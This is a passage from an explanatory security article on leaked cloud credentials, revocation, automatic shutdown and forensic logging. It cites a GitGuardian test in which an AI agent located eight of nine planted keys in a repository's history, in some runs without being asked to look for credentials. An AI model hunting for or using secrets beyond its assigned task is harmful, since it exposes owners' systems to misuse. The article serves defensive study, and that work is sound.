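GitGuardian also ran a controlled test, described by Help Net Security, of how well an agent finds such secrets. Researchers planted nine credentials in the configuration files, earlier versions and side branches of a simulated GitHub repository. They gave the repository to a version of ARTEX without a secrets scanner. Some prompts told the agent to look for exposed secrets, while others only asked it to assess the repository's security.

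In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine credentials. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt hadn't mentioned credentials. One that it found was an AWS key that had been in the current files for only one version before somebody deleted it. The agent used git and grep, which developers use every day.

The model refused to use the credentials, so the test measured only discovery. The results leave out any runs in which the agent didn't investigate, and the published account doesn't give the number of runs. Searching one small repository is much easier than finding a particular company's key among all the public code on GitHub. GitGuardian has an interest in making leaked secrets look urgent, and the Help Net Security article takes GitGuardian's point of view. The test is still good evidence that deleting a key from the current files won't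 hide it from an agent that has the repository.

A retailer that scans its own repositories could find its key first, but it would have to revoke the key promptly. GitGuardian warns that a process with a ticket queue and a weekly change window will be too slow to stop an agent. If the retailer found the key on a Monday and revoked it the following Sunday, an agent would have six more days to use it.

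### What revocation leaves behind

Disabling a key makes the platform refuse new requests signed with it, once the change has spread through the platform's systems. It doesn't undo anything the intruder has already done with the key. In the example account, several problems would remain after the retailer disabled the reporting agent's old key:

| What remains | What the retailer has to do |
|---|---|
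| Temporary sessions that the intruder started with the key | Cancel them or wait until they expire |
| The new administrator, backup-helper, and any keys made for it | Delete the user and its keys |
| The altered function, which may create another administrator on its next run | Stop the function and restore its code |
| The database password, if the intruder read it | Change the password |
| Copies of the order files | Nothing can bring them back |

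On AWS, an account owner can cancel a role's existing sessions by denying requests from every session that began before a chosen time. The retailer's own programs would then have to start new sessions. An intruder could start one too if the original key still worked, so the retailer should disable the key first.

The altered function is easy to overlook because the intruder no longer needs a credential to use it. If the retailer deleted the user backup-helper but left the function in place, it could recreate that user the next night.

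In the attack on ConnectWise's customers, ConnectWise cancelled the stolen credential, but the attacker had already added new passwords to two other applications at one customer. The attacker could have used either password to return. iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) reports that one of the applications belonged to the security company Huntress. Huntress found and removed the rogue credential, and advised other customers to check every application for credentials added since 13 October.

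ConnectWise couldn't see into its customers' tenants. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* therefore recommends a drill in which a customer disconnects a supplier and then tests whether old tokens, new credentials, role assignments and open sessions still work. The customer should rely on its own logs and actual access attempts, because the supplier can confirm only that it has changed its own credential.

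An incomplete repair is dangerous because intruders come back. CERT-In told Indian organisations to expect repeat attempts within days or weeks of an exposure, and Barracuda's attacker left a backdoor. If the retailer disables the old key but misses backup-helper, a returning intruder will already have administrator access.

### Refusing requests or responding faster

Microsoft's case has strengthened the argument for refusing harmful requests instead of responding to them afterward. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes a hypothetical security team that aims to answer every alarm within five minutes. The team could meet that target and still start work after the data was gone.

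The essay's main example is a software vendor that organises engineering drawings for a manufacturer. Overnight, the vendor's account reads thousands of files, as it should, then requests one drawing belonging to another customer. An alarm based on volume would miss that request. A file service that enforces the limits of the vendor's assignment can refuse it without anyone having to establish whether the vendor made a mistake, lost its credentials or was running an agent.

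Others put more weight on speed. GitGuardian says companies should automate revocation because people can't keep up. According to Cybersecurity360, Microsoft considers bursts of varied and unusual requests from one source the most reliable sign of ARTEX. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) lists closer monitoring of cloud identities among the measures that are part of the FBI's advice or underlie it, and adds that companies need to rehearse their response.

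The case for detection is strongest where the owner has set the limits badly or forgotten to set them. The vendor's key to Barracuda's cloud should have stopped giving any access when the vendor finished its work, but the platform had no way to detect that the project was over. A file service can enforce an assignment only if somebody has written it down and kept it up to date. Detection is also the only option when the harmful requests fall within the assignment, as when a thief copies the retailer's orders folder with the reporting agent's credential.

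Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the owner can describe the harmful request in advance. The retailer knows that its reporting agent never needs the database password, so it should refuse that request rather than wait for an alarm. It can't refuse every read of the orders folder, but copying 50,000 files takes long enough for an automatic response to save most of them. Timing is a strong reason to refuse requests for secrets or new administrators, because one successful request is enough to do the harm.

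The essay suggests testing the limits on a supplier's access with harmless records, some of them outside the supplier's assignment. The owner checks that the supplier can finish its work and that the service refuses every request for records outside the assignment. The retailer could do the same by placing a few invented files beside the orders folder and asking the reporting agent to retrieve them.

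### The cost of automatic shutdown

A program that revokes access without human approval will sometimes cut off legitimate work. When ConnectWise shut down its backup service in October in response to a real attack, its customers couldn't make new backups or restore old ones. Eurasia Review notes a gap between the last backup before the shutdown and the first one after it. A false alarm would have caused the same interruption with no attack to stop.

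The invented alarm on administrator actions produced about 9 true alarms and 73 false ones a year. If each one triggered an automatic shutdown, the response would be worth its cost only if:

9 × harm prevented by a justified shutdown > 73 × cost of a mistaken one

A justified shutdown would have to prevent about eight times as much harm as a mistaken one causes. The reporting agent easily meets this condition, since stopping it by mistake only delays a nightly summary. The condition is harder to meet for a service account that processes payments, because every mistaken shutdown stops sales.

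The retailer can reduce disruption by suspending one permission instead of the whole principal. For example, its deployment role sometimes needs to replace a function's code. If the role does so at an unusual hour, a program could block further code changes until a person has checked, while letting the role's other work continue.

A decoy key causes so few false alarms that an automatic response is nearly always justified. The program should revoke the real keys stored in the same repository, since revoking the decoy would achieve nothing.

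An intruder who knew the rule and held a key with few permissions could also exploit automatic shutdown by deliberately setting off alarms to stop the retailer's systems. The program should therefore cut off only the principal that made the request and leave any wider shutdown to a person. Eurasia Review likewise recommends that companies agree in advance who makes that decision and how the business will run while a service is disconnected.

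### What the logs provide after the harm

Logs remain useful even when the response comes too late, because the owner still has to find out what the intruder took and changed, and how they got in. At Barracuda, the logs recorded too little to establish what the attacker had seen. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the company assumed the worst and replaced every key within the attacker's reach. With better logs, it might have needed to replace fewer.

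Stores of secrets are a particular weakness. Microsoft's incident response team has investigated attacks on one such store, Key Vault, and found that they often leave little evidence if the customer hasn't turned on detailed logging. Without those logs, a company may know that an intruder could read 200 secrets but not which ones they read, so it has to change all 200.

Soha reports that the FBI advises victims to preserve sign-in logs and other evidence before revoking credentials, but not to delay urgent containment. These instructions can conflict when an attack takes five minutes. Disabling an identity instead of deleting it stops the access and leaves the identity's settings for investigators to examine. Huntress advised ConnectWise's customers to disable the affected applications rather than delete them.

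The FBI told organisations to check their logs back to at least 1 October for activity connected with ConnectWise. Its alert came out 43 days after that date, but Entra's standard logs last for 30 days at most. A customer that had never exported its logs would have lost the earliest sign-in records it was told to check by the day the alert came out.

If the retailer had turned on data events, its log of the theft at 02:11 would list the 8,400 order files that the intruder fetched before the automatic response took effect. The retailer could then warn only the customers named in those files. Without data events, it would have to assume that the intruder had copied all 50,000 files.
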